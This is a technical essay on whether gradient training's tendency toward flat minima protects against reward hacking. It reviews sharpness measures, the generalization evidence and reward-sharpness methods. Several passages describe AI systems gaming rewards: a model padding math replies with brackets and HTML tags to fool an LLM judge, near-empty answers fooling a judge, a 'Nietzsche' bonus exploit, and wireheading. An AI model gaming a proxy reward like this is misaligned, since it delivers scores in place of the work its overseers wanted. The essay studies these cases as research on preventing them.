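# Sharp minima in parameter space and narrow optima in reward over behaviors

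## Two landscapes and the argument that joins them

Engineers train a neural network by adjusting its *parameters*, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its output for each input. Researchers call a trained network *sharp* if small changes to its weights make its score much worse, and *flat* if they barely affect it. A large literature going back to the 1990s connects flat solutions with good performance on data not used in training. People who study reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, also use "sharp" to describe a strategy that earns a very high reward when almost all similar strategies earn a low one. The question of whether we can learn much about such strategies from the results about weights is muddled, partly because people use the same word for both.

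In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on grade-school math problems, with a second language model as the judge. The trained model began filling its replies with extra brackets and new HTML tags, which raised the scores the judge gave while the share of correct answers fell.

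This trick could be sharp in two senses, each with its own test. One could take a reply full of brackets, delete a few by hand, and show both versions to the judge. If the score collapses, the trick depends on an exact format. Or one could add a little random noise to the model's weights, have it write new replies, and see whether the average score collapses. Because the first test changes the text and the second changes the weights, their results may not agree.

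### Policies, returns and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. A *policy*, written π, is the rule the system uses to choose an action from what it observes. A robot's action may be a set of motor torques. For language models, Ackermann and colleagues follow the convention that the observation is the prompt s and the action is the whole reply a. A neural network's policy depends on its parameters θ, so π_θ(a|s) is the probability that a network with parameters θ gives reply a to prompt s. *Behavior* means the system's replies, actions or trajectories, whatever weights produce them.

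A *reward* R(s, a) is a number that scores the action. The *return* is the reward that the policy earns on average:

J(θ) = E[R(s, a)], with s drawn from the prompts and a drawn from π_θ(a|s).

In tasks with many steps, such as walking, the return is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

*Gradient training* raises J(θ) in small steps. The gradient ∇J(θ) lists, for every parameter, how fast the return would rise if that parameter alone went up, and each step moves all the parameters a short way in the direction of the gradient. Nobody can compute it exactly for a language model, since that would mean scoring every possible reply, so *policy gradient* methods estimate it from samples:

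∇J(θ) = E[(R(s, a) − b(s)) ∇ log π_θ(a|s)].

The method samples several replies to a prompt, compares the reward of each with a baseline b(s), such as the average over those replies, and shifts the weights so that replies above the baseline become more probable and the rest less so. The reward enters the gradient estimate only as a number attached to each sampled reply, so an exploit that never appears in the samples contributes nothing. The update changes the weights and doesn't edit any reply directly.

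Designers rarely have the reward they care about, so training uses a *proxy reward*, such as a judge's score or the output of a model fitted to human preferences. The *true reward* is the one the designers meant, which here is for a correct solution. An *exploit*, or *reward hack*, is a behavior that scores high on the proxy and low on the true reward. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues found that, across a wide range of environments and reward functions, optimizing an imperfect proxy beyond some critical point often lowers performance on the true objective, as Goodhart's law predicts.

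*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues that limits how much a better proxy can help. Two rewards are unhackable if no change of policy raises the return under one while lowering it under the other. Suppose the available policies include an open set, roughly a solid region in which one can shift the probabilities a little in every direction. Then two unhackable rewards must rank all the policies identically, unless one of them is trivial, meaning that it rates every policy the same. If there are only finitely many policies, then under a mild condition every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is nontrivial and ranks the policies differently. A network whose weights vary continuously looks more like the first case.

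However, the theorem shows only that proxy and true reward rank some pair of policies differently. It leaves open whether training would ever move from one of those policies to the other. An optimist can therefore grant that exploits exist and still argue that gradient training is unlikely to find them.

### From weights to behavior, and from behavior to reward

The return looks like a single function of θ, but it has two stages. The weights fix a policy, and the policy earns a reward:

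parameters θ → policy π_θ → return J(θ).

Write μ for the map from parameters to policies and V for the map from policies to average reward. Then J(θ) = V(μ(θ)).

Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, split the ordinary training loss in the same way, into a map μ from parameters to functions followed by a map from functions to a number. They studied critical points, where the gradient is zero and gradient training can stall. They call a critical point *pure* if the network's function is itself a critical point of the loss among the functions the network can express. A critical point is *spurious* if the function could improve but μ is degenerate there, so that small weight changes fail, to first order, to move the function in the direction that would help.

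A network with two weights and output w₂w₁x illustrates this. Suppose the target is the function x, so that the loss is (w₂w₁ − 1)². At w₁ = w₂ = 0 the network wrongly outputs zero, but the gradient vanishes because moving either weight alone leaves the product at zero. At w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1 the network computes the same function and has the same loss, but the slope with respect to w₁ is −2, so training can make progress immediately. This difference in the loss landscape around the two points comes entirely from μ.

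That example concerns slope, but the same split applies to sharpness, which depends on how the score changes over a whole neighborhood. V has a landscape over behavior, which one explores by changing a reply, or the policy that writes it, and scoring the result. The landscape over parameters, which one explores by making small changes to the weights, depends on both V and μ.

An optimum can be narrow in reward over behaviors but flat in parameter space. Suppose there is one prompt, and a judge gives a reward of 1 to a reply with one exact tag and 0 to everything else, including replies that differ by a single character. If distance is the number of edited characters, this optimum is as isolated as possible. Now let a single parameter θ set the probability of the winning reply through the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so that J(θ) = p. At θ = 10 the return is 0.99995, and lowering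 θ by a whole unit only reduces it to 0.99988, so the return is nearly flat in θ. This example has only one weight and one prompt, so it proves that the two landscapes can differ in this way, but not how often they do in real networks, which share their weights across enormous numbers of prompts.

The distinction disappears when the parameters are the action probabilities themselves, with one number θ_{s,a} = π_θ(a|s) for each pair of state and action. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) begins with this case. μ then changes nothing, so the gradient with respect to the parameters is the gradient with respect to the policy. Such a table works for small problems. For replies of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, it would need about 10^470 entries per prompt, so engineers use a network instead, which makes μ complicated. *A general class of surrogate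 functions for stable and efficient reinforcement learning* (2021) makes the same distinction in general terms, treating the mathematical representation of a policy and the parameterized model that realizes it as independent choices.

### The argument in three sentences

The optimistic argument is short:

> Gradient training tends to end at flat solutions. Exploits are sharp. So gradient training tends to miss exploits.

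Both premises have some basis. The claim about training draws on work on *implicit regularization*, a preference among solutions that comes from the training algorithm rather than from a term in the objective. In that work, the solutions are settings of a network's weights.

The claim about exploits has a different origin. *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF*, an essay that proposes a modified training algorithm, starts from the intuition that an agent with a reward-hacking policy "has entered a sharp region in the policy space". Its reasoning is that writing relevant and coherent text depends on the whole distribution over words in a complicated way, so using a few particular words more often is unlikely to improve real quality much. If the reward jumps after such a small change, the most likely explanation is a flaw in the reward. The essay's example is a reward model that gives too much reward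 to any text containing the word "Nietzsche".

This reasoning is decent, but it compares a policy with other policies that write slightly different text, and it never mentions weights. "Sharp" therefore means one thing in the sentence about training and another in the sentence about exploits, so the conclusion does not follow. The argument would work if an exploit whose near variants earn much less reward also sat at a point where small weight changes raise the loss a lot. *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* gives a reason to doubt this premise, which is that the relation between parameters and policy is so non-linear that sharpness among policies may not be detectable among weights.

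The claim about exploits has exceptions even as a claim only about behavior. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed into near-empty answers. The judge kept rewarding them, and many different empty answers worked.

*Sharp* and *flat* describe parameters. A point is sharp if small changes to the weights change the loss or return a lot. *Narrow* and *broad* describe behavior. An optimum is narrow if nearby variants, under a stated distance, earn much less. The definition must specify a distance because there is no obvious way to measure how far apart two replies are, since they can differ by one character and have opposite meanings. In these terms, the premises are "gradient training tends to end at flat solutions" and "exploits are narrow", which makes the gap between them and the conclusion much harder to miss.

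Published papers use the terms more loosely. Ackermann and colleagues write of both "sharp maxima in action space" and flatness in parameter space. They know the two differ, since they derive a link between them under explicit assumptions, and they warn that a preference for flatness could also favor maxima of the proxy that are flat and wrong. *Reward Sharpness Aware Fine Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026), a paper on image generators, calls the reward landscape sharp with respect to the image that the reward model scores. This is narrowness, because the image is the generator's output.

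Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, define flatness and action robustness separately. A maximum is flat if the return stays the same under every weight change up to a certain size. A policy is action robust if the return stays the same under every change to its actions up to a certain size. They then ask how the two sizes relate. Their opening example is an agent that must get past two obstacles with a very narrow path between them, where a slight deviation can cause a collision. The route through the gap is a narrow optimum, and one can see that from the map without knowing the agent's weights.

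### Amortized and direct optimization

The argument usually concerns systems that use amortized rather than direct optimization. Both methods apply when each situation x calls for finding the y that minimizes some objective f(y; x). *Direct optimization* solves each problem from scratch, as a chess program does when it searches through possible continuations before every move. *Amortized optimization* trains a network over many situations to map x straight to a good y, then answers by evaluating the network. It is called amortized because the computation spent on training is spread over many later answers, each of which takes little computation. In an example from *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022), a network handles a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds. Amos defines a *fully amortized* model as one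 that has no access to f when it answers, and standard reinforcement learning policies belong to this class.

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from the AI company Conjecture, applies the distinction to AI safety. Policy gradient training uses reward only to update the policy's weights. In a new situation, the policy generalizes from behavior that earned reward during training rather than searching for reward. The landscape over weights matters for such a policy because any exploit it has must correspond to weights that training could reach. A direct optimizer lacks this protection. If it searches over replies using the proxy as its score, it keeps the highest-scoring reply it finds, however narrow the optimum, without any change to the weights.

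*Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (2020) compares two kinds of policy on simulated control tasks. Policies that chose an action in one pass came close to the best available action but in some cases missed it, while policies that refined their choice over several steps found it. None of these actions was an exploit, but a search that finds better actions can also find mistaken ones that earn more reward.

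Many systems mix direct and amortized optimization. The Go program AlphaGo used learned predictions to guide a tree search. Amos calls a model *semi-amortized* if it uses the objective while computing its answer. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* counts chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, as a very basic form of direct optimization. A language model that drafts a hundred replies and submits the one a proxy judge scores highest also mixes the two. The flatness of the loss around the model's weights is relevant to which drafts it is likely to write, while the judge's errors affect which one it submits.

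## What makes a minimum sharp in parameter space

The definition of sharpness does not specify whether a "small change" to the weights means the worst change of a given size or a random one. Researchers use several measures, which can rank the same two points in opposite orders. Most of the work concerns a training loss L(θ), so a sharp point means a sharp minimum. For a return J(θ), the same formulas apply to −J(θ).

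### Four measures

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so a small weight change δ raises the loss by approximately

L(θ + δ) − L(θ) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along one of them. Consider a loss with two parameters and curvatures of 100 and 1:

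L(a, b) = ½(100a² + b²).

The minimum is at a = b = 0. Moving a by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, while moving b by 0.1 raises it by 0.005.

The *largest eigenvalue* of the Hessian, λ_max, is the curvature in the steepest direction, which here is 100. The *trace* is the sum of the eigenvalues, here 101. The other two measures depend on the size of the weight change. *Worst-case sharpness* is the largest rise in loss within a ball of radius ρ around the minimum. In this example it is ½ · 100 · ρ², or 0.5 for ρ = 0.1. *Average-case sharpness* is the expected rise in loss after adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. It equals ½σ² times the trace, or 0.505 for σ = 0.1.

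A second bowl, with a curvature of 60 in both directions, shows how the measures can disagree:

| Measure | Curvatures 100 and 1 | Curvatures 60 and 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 100 | 60 |
| Trace | 101 | 120 |
| Worst-case rise, ρ = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Average rise, σ = 0.1 | 0.505 | 0.6 |

The second bowl is flatter by the largest eigenvalue and the worst case, but sharper by the trace and the average. (The average can exceed the worst case in this table because noise of 0.1 on each of two weights moves the point by about 0.14 in total, which is outside the ball. A random step of length exactly 0.1 in the first bowl raises the loss by 0.25 on average.)

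The gap between the worst-case and average rise in loss grows with the number of weights. Suppose a network has a million weights, a curvature of 100 in one direction and no curvature in any other. A step of length 0.1 in the curved direction raises the loss by 0.5, but a random step of the same length raises it by about 0.0000005 on average. So a network can tolerate a lot of random noise and still be very sensitive to one particular change.

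These formulas assume that the gradient is zero. Away from a minimum, the slope still cancels out of the average, since noise goes uphill as often as downhill, but it doesn't cancel out of the worst case. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that worst-case sharpness with a small radius then mostly measures the size of the gradient. This matters for any policy whose training stopped before it reached an optimum.

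### Why flatness seemed to matter

Interest in flat minima comes from the study of *generalization*, which means doing well on data not used in training. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. A newer measure, the local learning coefficient, describes how fast the volume of such a region shrinks as the tolerance tightens. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) summarizes Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's reasoning in terms of description length. The weights at a flat minimum can be written with few digits and no loss of accuracy, so the model has a short description and is simple in that sense, and simple models should generalize better. In the first bowl, keeping the rise in loss below 0.005 means specifying a to within 0.01 but b only to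 within 0.1, so a needs one more decimal digit. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added that flatness alone does not ensure a short description, and that a minimum should be equally flat for each parameter.

*PAC-Bayes* bounds make this argument more formal. They limit the expected test error of a network with noisy weights, using its average training loss plus a penalty for how far the distribution of those weights is from one chosen before seeing the data. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) explains that at a flat minimum, the expected loss stays low even when a lot of noise is added to the weights, which tightens the bound.

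The experimental case grew from work on batch size, the number of examples used to estimate each gradient. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) recounts that Keskar and colleagues found that smaller batches gave flatter minima and better generalization, which suggested that ordinary noisy training already tends toward flat minima. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) reports that sharpness measures performed best among more than 40 candidate predictors of generalization in a large 2019 comparison by Jiang and colleagues.

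Foret and colleagues then made flatness a training target, in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). Their method, usually called SAM, minimizes the highest loss within a small ball around the weights:

min over θ of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε).

Finding the true maximum takes too much computation, so SAM takes one step of length ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This roughly doubles the computation per update. SAM improved accuracy on standard image benchmarks, and many people took its success as evidence that flatness causes good generalization.

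In all this work, generalization means that *the same loss* is low on new examples. A bracket trick that raises a judge's score as much on new math problems as on the training problems generalizes perfectly in this sense. So even a perfect link between flatness and generalization would not show that flat solutions avoid exploits.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that most measures of flatness have a basic problem. One can see it in the two-weight network from the previous section,

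f(x) = w₁w₂x,

with the target function x. Adding a factor of ½ for convenience, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², and every pair of weights whose product is 1 is a perfect solution. At any such pair the Hessian is

H = [[w₂², 1], [1, w₁²]].

Its eigenvalues are w₁² + w₂² and 0, so the largest eigenvalue and the trace are both w₁² + w₂².

Now multiply w₁ by some number α and divide w₂ by α. The product doesn't change, so the network gives exactly the same output for every possible input. The curvature does change:

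| w₁ | w₂ | Function | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | x | 100.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | x | 10,000.0001 |

Changing w₂ directly shows the same thing. At (1, 1), raising w₂ by 0.1 changes the function to 1.1x and raises the loss to 0.005. At (10, 0.1), the same change doubles the output and raises the loss to 0.5.

Worst-case sharpness fails in the same way. At (0.1, 10), a ball of radius 0.1 includes a point where w₁ is zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. Volume fails for a different reason, because the perfect solutions form a curve that extends to infinity, and the strip of good solutions around it has infinite total area even though it gets thinner. By that measure every minimum is infinitely flat, and Dinh and colleagues proved the same for networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs).

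A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its input by a positive α multiplies its output by α. One can therefore multiply the weights into a ReLU by α and divide the weights out of it by α without changing the function the network computes. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) writes out this rescaling with a separate factor for every hidden unit. Transformers, which underlie modern language models, have similar symmetries. For example, multiplying the "query" weights in an attention layer and dividing the "key" weights by the same number leaves the attention scores unchanged. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) extends the result to a broad family of such symmetries and proves that one can move from any minimum to an arbitrarily sharp one without the loss ever rising.

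Raw sharpness is therefore a property of a particular set of weights, not of the function they compute. Two language models that give the same reply to every prompt, including replies that exploit the reward, earn the same rewards but can have very different curvatures.

### Two replies

One response, *adaptive sharpness*, measures weight changes relative to the size of each weight, so a weight of 10 can move a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. In the example, raising both weights by 10% multiplies the output by 1.21 at every solution. At every point on the curve, multiplying each entry of the Hessian by the sizes of the two corresponding weights gives [[1, 1], [1, 1]], whose largest eigenvalue is 2.

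This removes the problem that Dinh and colleagues raised, but a related one remains. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as correct predictions become more confident. Once a classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its output layer pushes both the loss and the adaptive sharpness toward zero without changing its answers. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also tested a version of adaptive sharpness that normalizes the outputs first.

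Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found a related fault in a popular shortcut for *relative flatness*, a measure that combines the curvature of the last layer with the size of its weights. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class shifts all the class scores equally, so the predicted probabilities stay the same. The exact relative flatness also stays the same, but the shortcut's value can grow without limit. Subtracting the average weight vector before using the shortcut fixes the problem.

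The other reply is that training runs in particular coordinates. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) notes that rescaling changes the gradient as well as the Hessian, so the objection applies equally to gradient-based training. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 can settle at (1, 1) but overshoots and moves away from (10, 0.1), although both are perfect solutions that represent the same function. Raw sharpness can therefore help predict where training will end, even though it describes the function found there poorly.

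I think this reply is right but limited. Dinh and colleagues proved that sharp networks can generalize well, but not that ordinary training finds such networks. Whether flatness predicts generalization among the networks people train is an empirical question.

### The evidence on generalization

Andriushchenko and colleagues used adaptive sharpness to test two hypotheses. The strong hypothesis is that sharper models have higher test error, and the weak one is that at least the flattest models generalize well. They measured the rank correlation between sharpness and test error, which is 1 if the models are in the same order on both measures and −1 if the orders are opposite.

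The experiments supported neither hypothesis. Across 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the correlation was close to zero or negative, and by one version of the measure the flattest models tended to have the most errors. Fifty copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds, had error rates between 45% and 95% on one set of unusual test sentences, but the correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04. In a smaller experiment with 200 convolutional networks, flatter models did generalize better, but only among models with the same data augmentation settings. When the groups were pooled, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on normalization. Sharpness mostly tracked the learning rate, which helps generalization in some settings and hurts it in others.

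These are correlations, so they can't rule out that flatness helps when other things are equal. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) addressed this in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* by analyzing small networks exactly. Each input is a list of 1s and −1s, and the correct answer is the product of the first two. For a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms (constants added to each unit's input), they proved that the flattest perfect fits generalize, given enough training data. This result fails when the first layer has bias terms. One of the flattest solutions then has a separate unit for each training example and outputs zero for every other input, so it memorizes the data without learning the rule. Another solution is equally flat and gets every input right.

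The reason is easy to see from the formula for the trace. With squared error and a perfect fit to n examples,

Tr(H) = (2/n) Σᵢ ‖∇_θ f(xᵢ)‖².

The sum includes only training inputs, so it measures how much the network's outputs on those inputs change with its weights, not how the network behaves on other inputs. When Wen and colleagues trained the network with bias terms, SAM found a flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but that solution generalized much worse. With a simplified normalization layer, memorizing solutions were still among the flattest, yet SAM found one that generalized, so something other than low sharpness must explain its success there.

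Newer experiments on transformers support the same conclusion. They use *grokking*, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, begins to do well on new ones. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) found that relative flatness consistently predicted when generalization began, and that training networks away from flat solutions delayed it. They concluded that flatness may be necessary for generalization.

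By contrast, Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 97 or 113. SAM without weight decay produced the flattest solutions, and none of 180 runs generalized. Runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, ended at sharper solutions and generalized in 99% of cases. Adding SAM to weight decay made the networks generalize up to four times sooner, measured in passes through the data, although each pass with SAM takes about twice as much computation. So making these networks flatter was not enough to make them generalize, but it sped up the generalization that weight decay was already causing. Harwani isolated the two effects only in modular arithmetic, where researchers already knew that weight decay drives grokking.

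The two results conflict less than they appear to, because pushing a network away from flatness could delay generalization even if pushing it toward flatness cannot cause generalization. But Han and colleagues' intervention used the shortcut that Opazo criticized. In 45 paired tests, Opazo took networks with identical predictions and trained them for one step on that shortcut, and their predictions diverged. So it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from flatness itself.

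Some networks generalize better while becoming sharper. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compares image classifiers trained from the same starting weights with and without common aids to generalization. On the CIFAR-10 image set, a plain network reached 72% test accuracy with a relative flatness score of 35, where lower means flatter. Data augmentation and SAM together raised accuracy to 91% and the score to 4,971. Part of this gap in flatness may reflect confidence, since a confident fit lowers the curvature of cross-entropy, and the plain network fit its training images perfectly while the other fell slightly short. In a simpler experiment, the researchers moved two classes of points closer together. The networks still classified every test point correctly, but their minima became sharper, perhaps because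 a function that must draw a finer distinction needs more precise weights.

Some evidence also favors flatness. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a measure based on how unevenly curvature is spread across the Hessian's eigenvalues, and reports that it correlates strongly with generalization and that penalizing it during training improves results. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives generalization guarantees for transformers with both low sharpness and small weights. The condition on weight size matters, since *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) suggests that in some problems flat minima generalize only because they lie close to solutions with small weights. On balance, flatness is sometimes a useful clue about generalization, but it does not predict it reliably across models and is not sufficient for it.

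There is better evidence for flatness in its literal sense, that a model can withstand changes to its weights. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models with SAM and with a standard optimizer, then fine-tuned both on new material. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, the loss on the original data should rise by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, so the relevant curvature is in the direction of the move. In a 60-million-parameter model, fine-tuning on computer code raised the original loss by 0.1 after SAM and by 0.5 after standard training, even though the SAM model learned the code equally well. The SAM models also had lower curvature along the fine-tuning direction.

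The benefit carried over to a model with a billion parameters. A late phase of SAM training left it slightly worse on benchmarks (42.9 against 43.2), but it lost 31% less performance after fine-tuning on math and 40% less after compression to four bits per weight. It did not forget less after fine-tuning on music data. Watts and colleagues tested supervised fine-tuning and compression, but did not test how flatness affects a model that then goes through reinforcement learning.

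## What makes an optimum narrow in behavior

Whether an optimum is narrow depends on how we measure distance between behaviors. Suppose a judge gives full marks to a reply ending "Answer: 12" and none to a reply ending "Answer: 13". If distance is the number of edited characters, the first reply is a narrow optimum. If distance is difference in meaning, the two replies are far apart, and the first belongs to a broad region of full-mark replies that includes "The answer is twelve" and many other phrasings. The first reply may also be correct, so an optimum can be narrow under edit distance without being an exploit.

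### Four notions of narrowness

People call behavior narrow, or sharp, for at least four reasons:

- An optimum is *action-narrow* if, in one situation, actions close to the best one earn much less. This needs a distance between actions.
- An optimum is *policy-narrow* if whole policies close to the best one earn much less on average. This needs a distance between policies.
- A behavior is *rare* if some reference policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning, would almost never produce it.
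- A behavior is *fragile* if small errors in carrying it out destroy the reward. This needs a description of the errors.

A commenter on *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* proposed two examples that help separate these. In the first, a pilot can eject over the sea for 0 points or try to land on an aircraft carrier, which earns 100 points for a good landing and −1,000 for a crash. In the second, a student can do the math in an exam and score 80%, or cheat and score 100%. If the student is tired or drunk, doing the math scores 60%, while cheating gets caught and scores 0%. A third example is a judge that gives a reward of 1 to one string of 20 nonsense tokens and 0 to any string that differs from it by one token.

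| | Carrier landing | Cheating in an exam | Nonsense string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-narrow | In the last seconds, but not a mile out | Only when the teacher might look up | Yes, one wrong token loses everything |
| Policy-narrow (average if 1% of attempts fail) | Falls from 100 to 89 | Falls from 100 to 99 | Falls from 1 to 0.99 |
| Rare | Not among navy pilots | Not among students | About 1 in 10^94 if tokens are random |
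| Fragile | For a pilot with slow reactions | For a drunk student | Unless the model is almost certain of every token |

The nonsense string is as action-narrow as possible, yet a policy that gets it wrong 1% of the time loses only 1% of the reward. A landing policy with the same failure rate loses far more because each crash loses so much reward. Cheating isn't rare, so a method that discourages only rare behavior would hardly affect it.

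A behavior's rarity also doesn't depend on how the judge scores similar replies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often includes a penalty of β(log π(a) − log π_ref(a)) for drifting from a reference model. This penalty is larger for behaviors that are rarer under the reference model, whatever scores similar replies get. With β = 0.05, a model that always writes the nonsense string gets a penalty of about 10.8, far more than its reward of 1. The penalty is only 0.23 for a model that always does what the reference model does in one reply out of a hundred.

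### Expected reward has no curvature of its own

For a single decision, the expected reward is

J(π) = Σ_a π(a)R(a),

which is linear in the action probabilities. Moving a probability of δ from action a to action b changes J by δ(R(b) − R(a)), whatever the rest of the policy looks like. Every second derivative is zero. The best policy sits in a corner, with all its probability on the best action (or spread over several if they tie), and the return falls away from that corner in straight lines.

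The formula doesn't depend on which actions resemble each other. Suppose the judge in the third example starts giving a reward of 1 to every one-token variant of the string, and stops giving it to an equal number of unrelated replies. The optimum goes from isolated to broad under edit distance, but the landscape over action probabilities stays the same except for the labels on its axes. If the distance between two policies is how much probability has to move to turn the first into the second, then "always write this string" is as far from "always write this string with one typo" as it is from "always write a sonnet". So among stochastic policies, an optimum can be steep but not curved, and it can be narrow, in the sense of having worse neighbors, only after someone defines a distance between actions.

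The same holds for long tasks if we describe a policy by its visitation distribution, as *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) does. This distribution records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less. The expected reward is linear in these frequencies, so finding the best policy is a linear program. Its constraints ensure that the visits to each state match the policy's arrivals there.

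However, the return is not linear in the action probabilities at each step, and this can look like narrowness. *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* gives the example of wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of its own reward signal. If this takes five particular actions in a row, getting only four right earns much less. A policy that takes each correct action with probability p succeeds with probability p⁵, which is 0.95 at p = 0.99 but only 0.59 at p = 0.9. The return is therefore curved in p, although it is still linear in how often the full sequence occurs. The curve comes from the number of steps that must go right, so typing a five-character password produces the same one without any cheating.

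### Penalizing tokens that are too good

A method that uses only action probabilities and rewards has no curvature to detect, so it has to rely on slope. *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* does this, on the premise that a big jump in reward from a small change in wording probably comes from a flaw in the reward.

The method modifies PPO, a common policy gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update. PPO estimates the *advantage* of each sampled token, which is how much better it is than a random draw from the policy. The modified algorithm also estimates the advantage of the model's most probable token at every position, the "greedy" token, without inserting it into the reply. If this advantage is many standard deviations above the average for sampled tokens, an extra gradient step makes the greedy token less likely. The most valuable token would be a better target, but finding it would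 require evaluating the whole vocabulary at every position. The method uses the greedy token instead because training should eventually make the most valuable token the most probable.

The penalty is harsher when the greedy token already has a high probability p. Let G be its value and N the average value of the others. A sampled token is worth pG + (1 − p)N on average, so the greedy token's expected lead is

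G − [pG + (1 − p)N] = (1 − p)(G − N).

If G − N = 1, the expected lead is 0.9 at p = 0.1 but 0.1 at p = 0.9, so the same observed lead is much more suspicious at p = 0.9. The algorithm also multiplies the ordinary PPO update by a factor between 0 and 2. This factor approaches 2 when the greedy token is improbable. It approaches 0 when the model has collapsed onto that token, so only the penalty is left to reverse the collapse.

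The experiment used GPT-2 small, an old language model, with the prompt "Of the existential philosophers,". A sentiment classifier scored each continuation from about −0.5 to 0.5, but any continuation containing "Nietzsche" received 1.0. The developer trained 50 models with ordinary PPO and 50 with the new method. "Nietzsche" appeared in 85% of continuations from the PPO models and 26% from the models trained with the new method. The latter models' reward stayed below 0.5 for most of training, but near the end it rose into the range that requires "Nietzsche". They also stayed closer to the original model. The new method took 1.5 to 2.4 times as long to run as ordinary PPO.

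The method made this exploit less frequent but did not clearly make the models better. On the sentiment score without the bonus, the two groups differed by 0.002, well within the margin of error. The developer took this as evidence that the method does not reduce performance. The small difference also means that the exploit did no measurable harm, since the evaluation did not penalize repeating a philosopher's name, though the developer pointed out that a human evaluator would have.

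The essay also reports a test of the weights of twenty ordinary PPO models, ten trained with a reward that paid 1.0 for every "Nietzsche", without limit, and ten trained without the bonus. Small moves in the direction of greatest curvature gave similar results for both groups. Larger moves showed that the models that exploited the bonus were on something like a mountain, and the others on smaller hills. The difference was clearest when only the last layer moved. But a model that earns an unlimited bonus has more reward to lose, which could make its mountain taller whether or not exploits in general sit at sharp points.

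One commenter objected that the test suited the algorithm too well, because the exploit was a single token and the algorithm penalizes a single token at each position. If two different words earned the bonus, the algorithm could penalize only the more probable one at any given time. The commenter suggested a more realistic test with two reward models, one for training and one standing in for the true reward. The developer had already listed larger models, a real preference model and penalties on sequences of tokens as future work.

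A correct answer also has a large advantage when most other answers are wrong. In a math problem, the right digit may get the full reward and the other nine digits none. The essay's premise is plausible for sentiment or style, where no single word should matter so much, but it fails for tasks with checkable answers, which many language models now train on.

The commenter who proposed the exam example also objected that a more capable agent can make a narrow plan broad. A student who far outclasses the teacher can make a mistake while cheating and still recover. The developer questioned this, arguing that an agent's intelligence doesn't affect where the proxy and the true reward diverge, though it might affect which policies the agent reaches. The commenter answered with the carrier example, in which landing beats ejecting only if the chance of success is above 91%. A pilot who needs ten seconds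 to react can't correct a late mistake and should eject, but a pilot who reacts in a tenth of a second can correct it and so has room for error when landing. The commenter added that an agent that searches more policies is more likely to find a broad exploit, even if 99% of exploits are narrow.

The developer and the commenter were discussing different properties. The developer is right if distance is measured between sequences of stick movements, because the same sequences lead to the same crashes for both pilots. The commenter is right about fragility, which depends on who is flying. Fragility is more relevant to training, because a policy gradient samples the system's own attempts, including its mistakes and corrections.

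### Noise in acting

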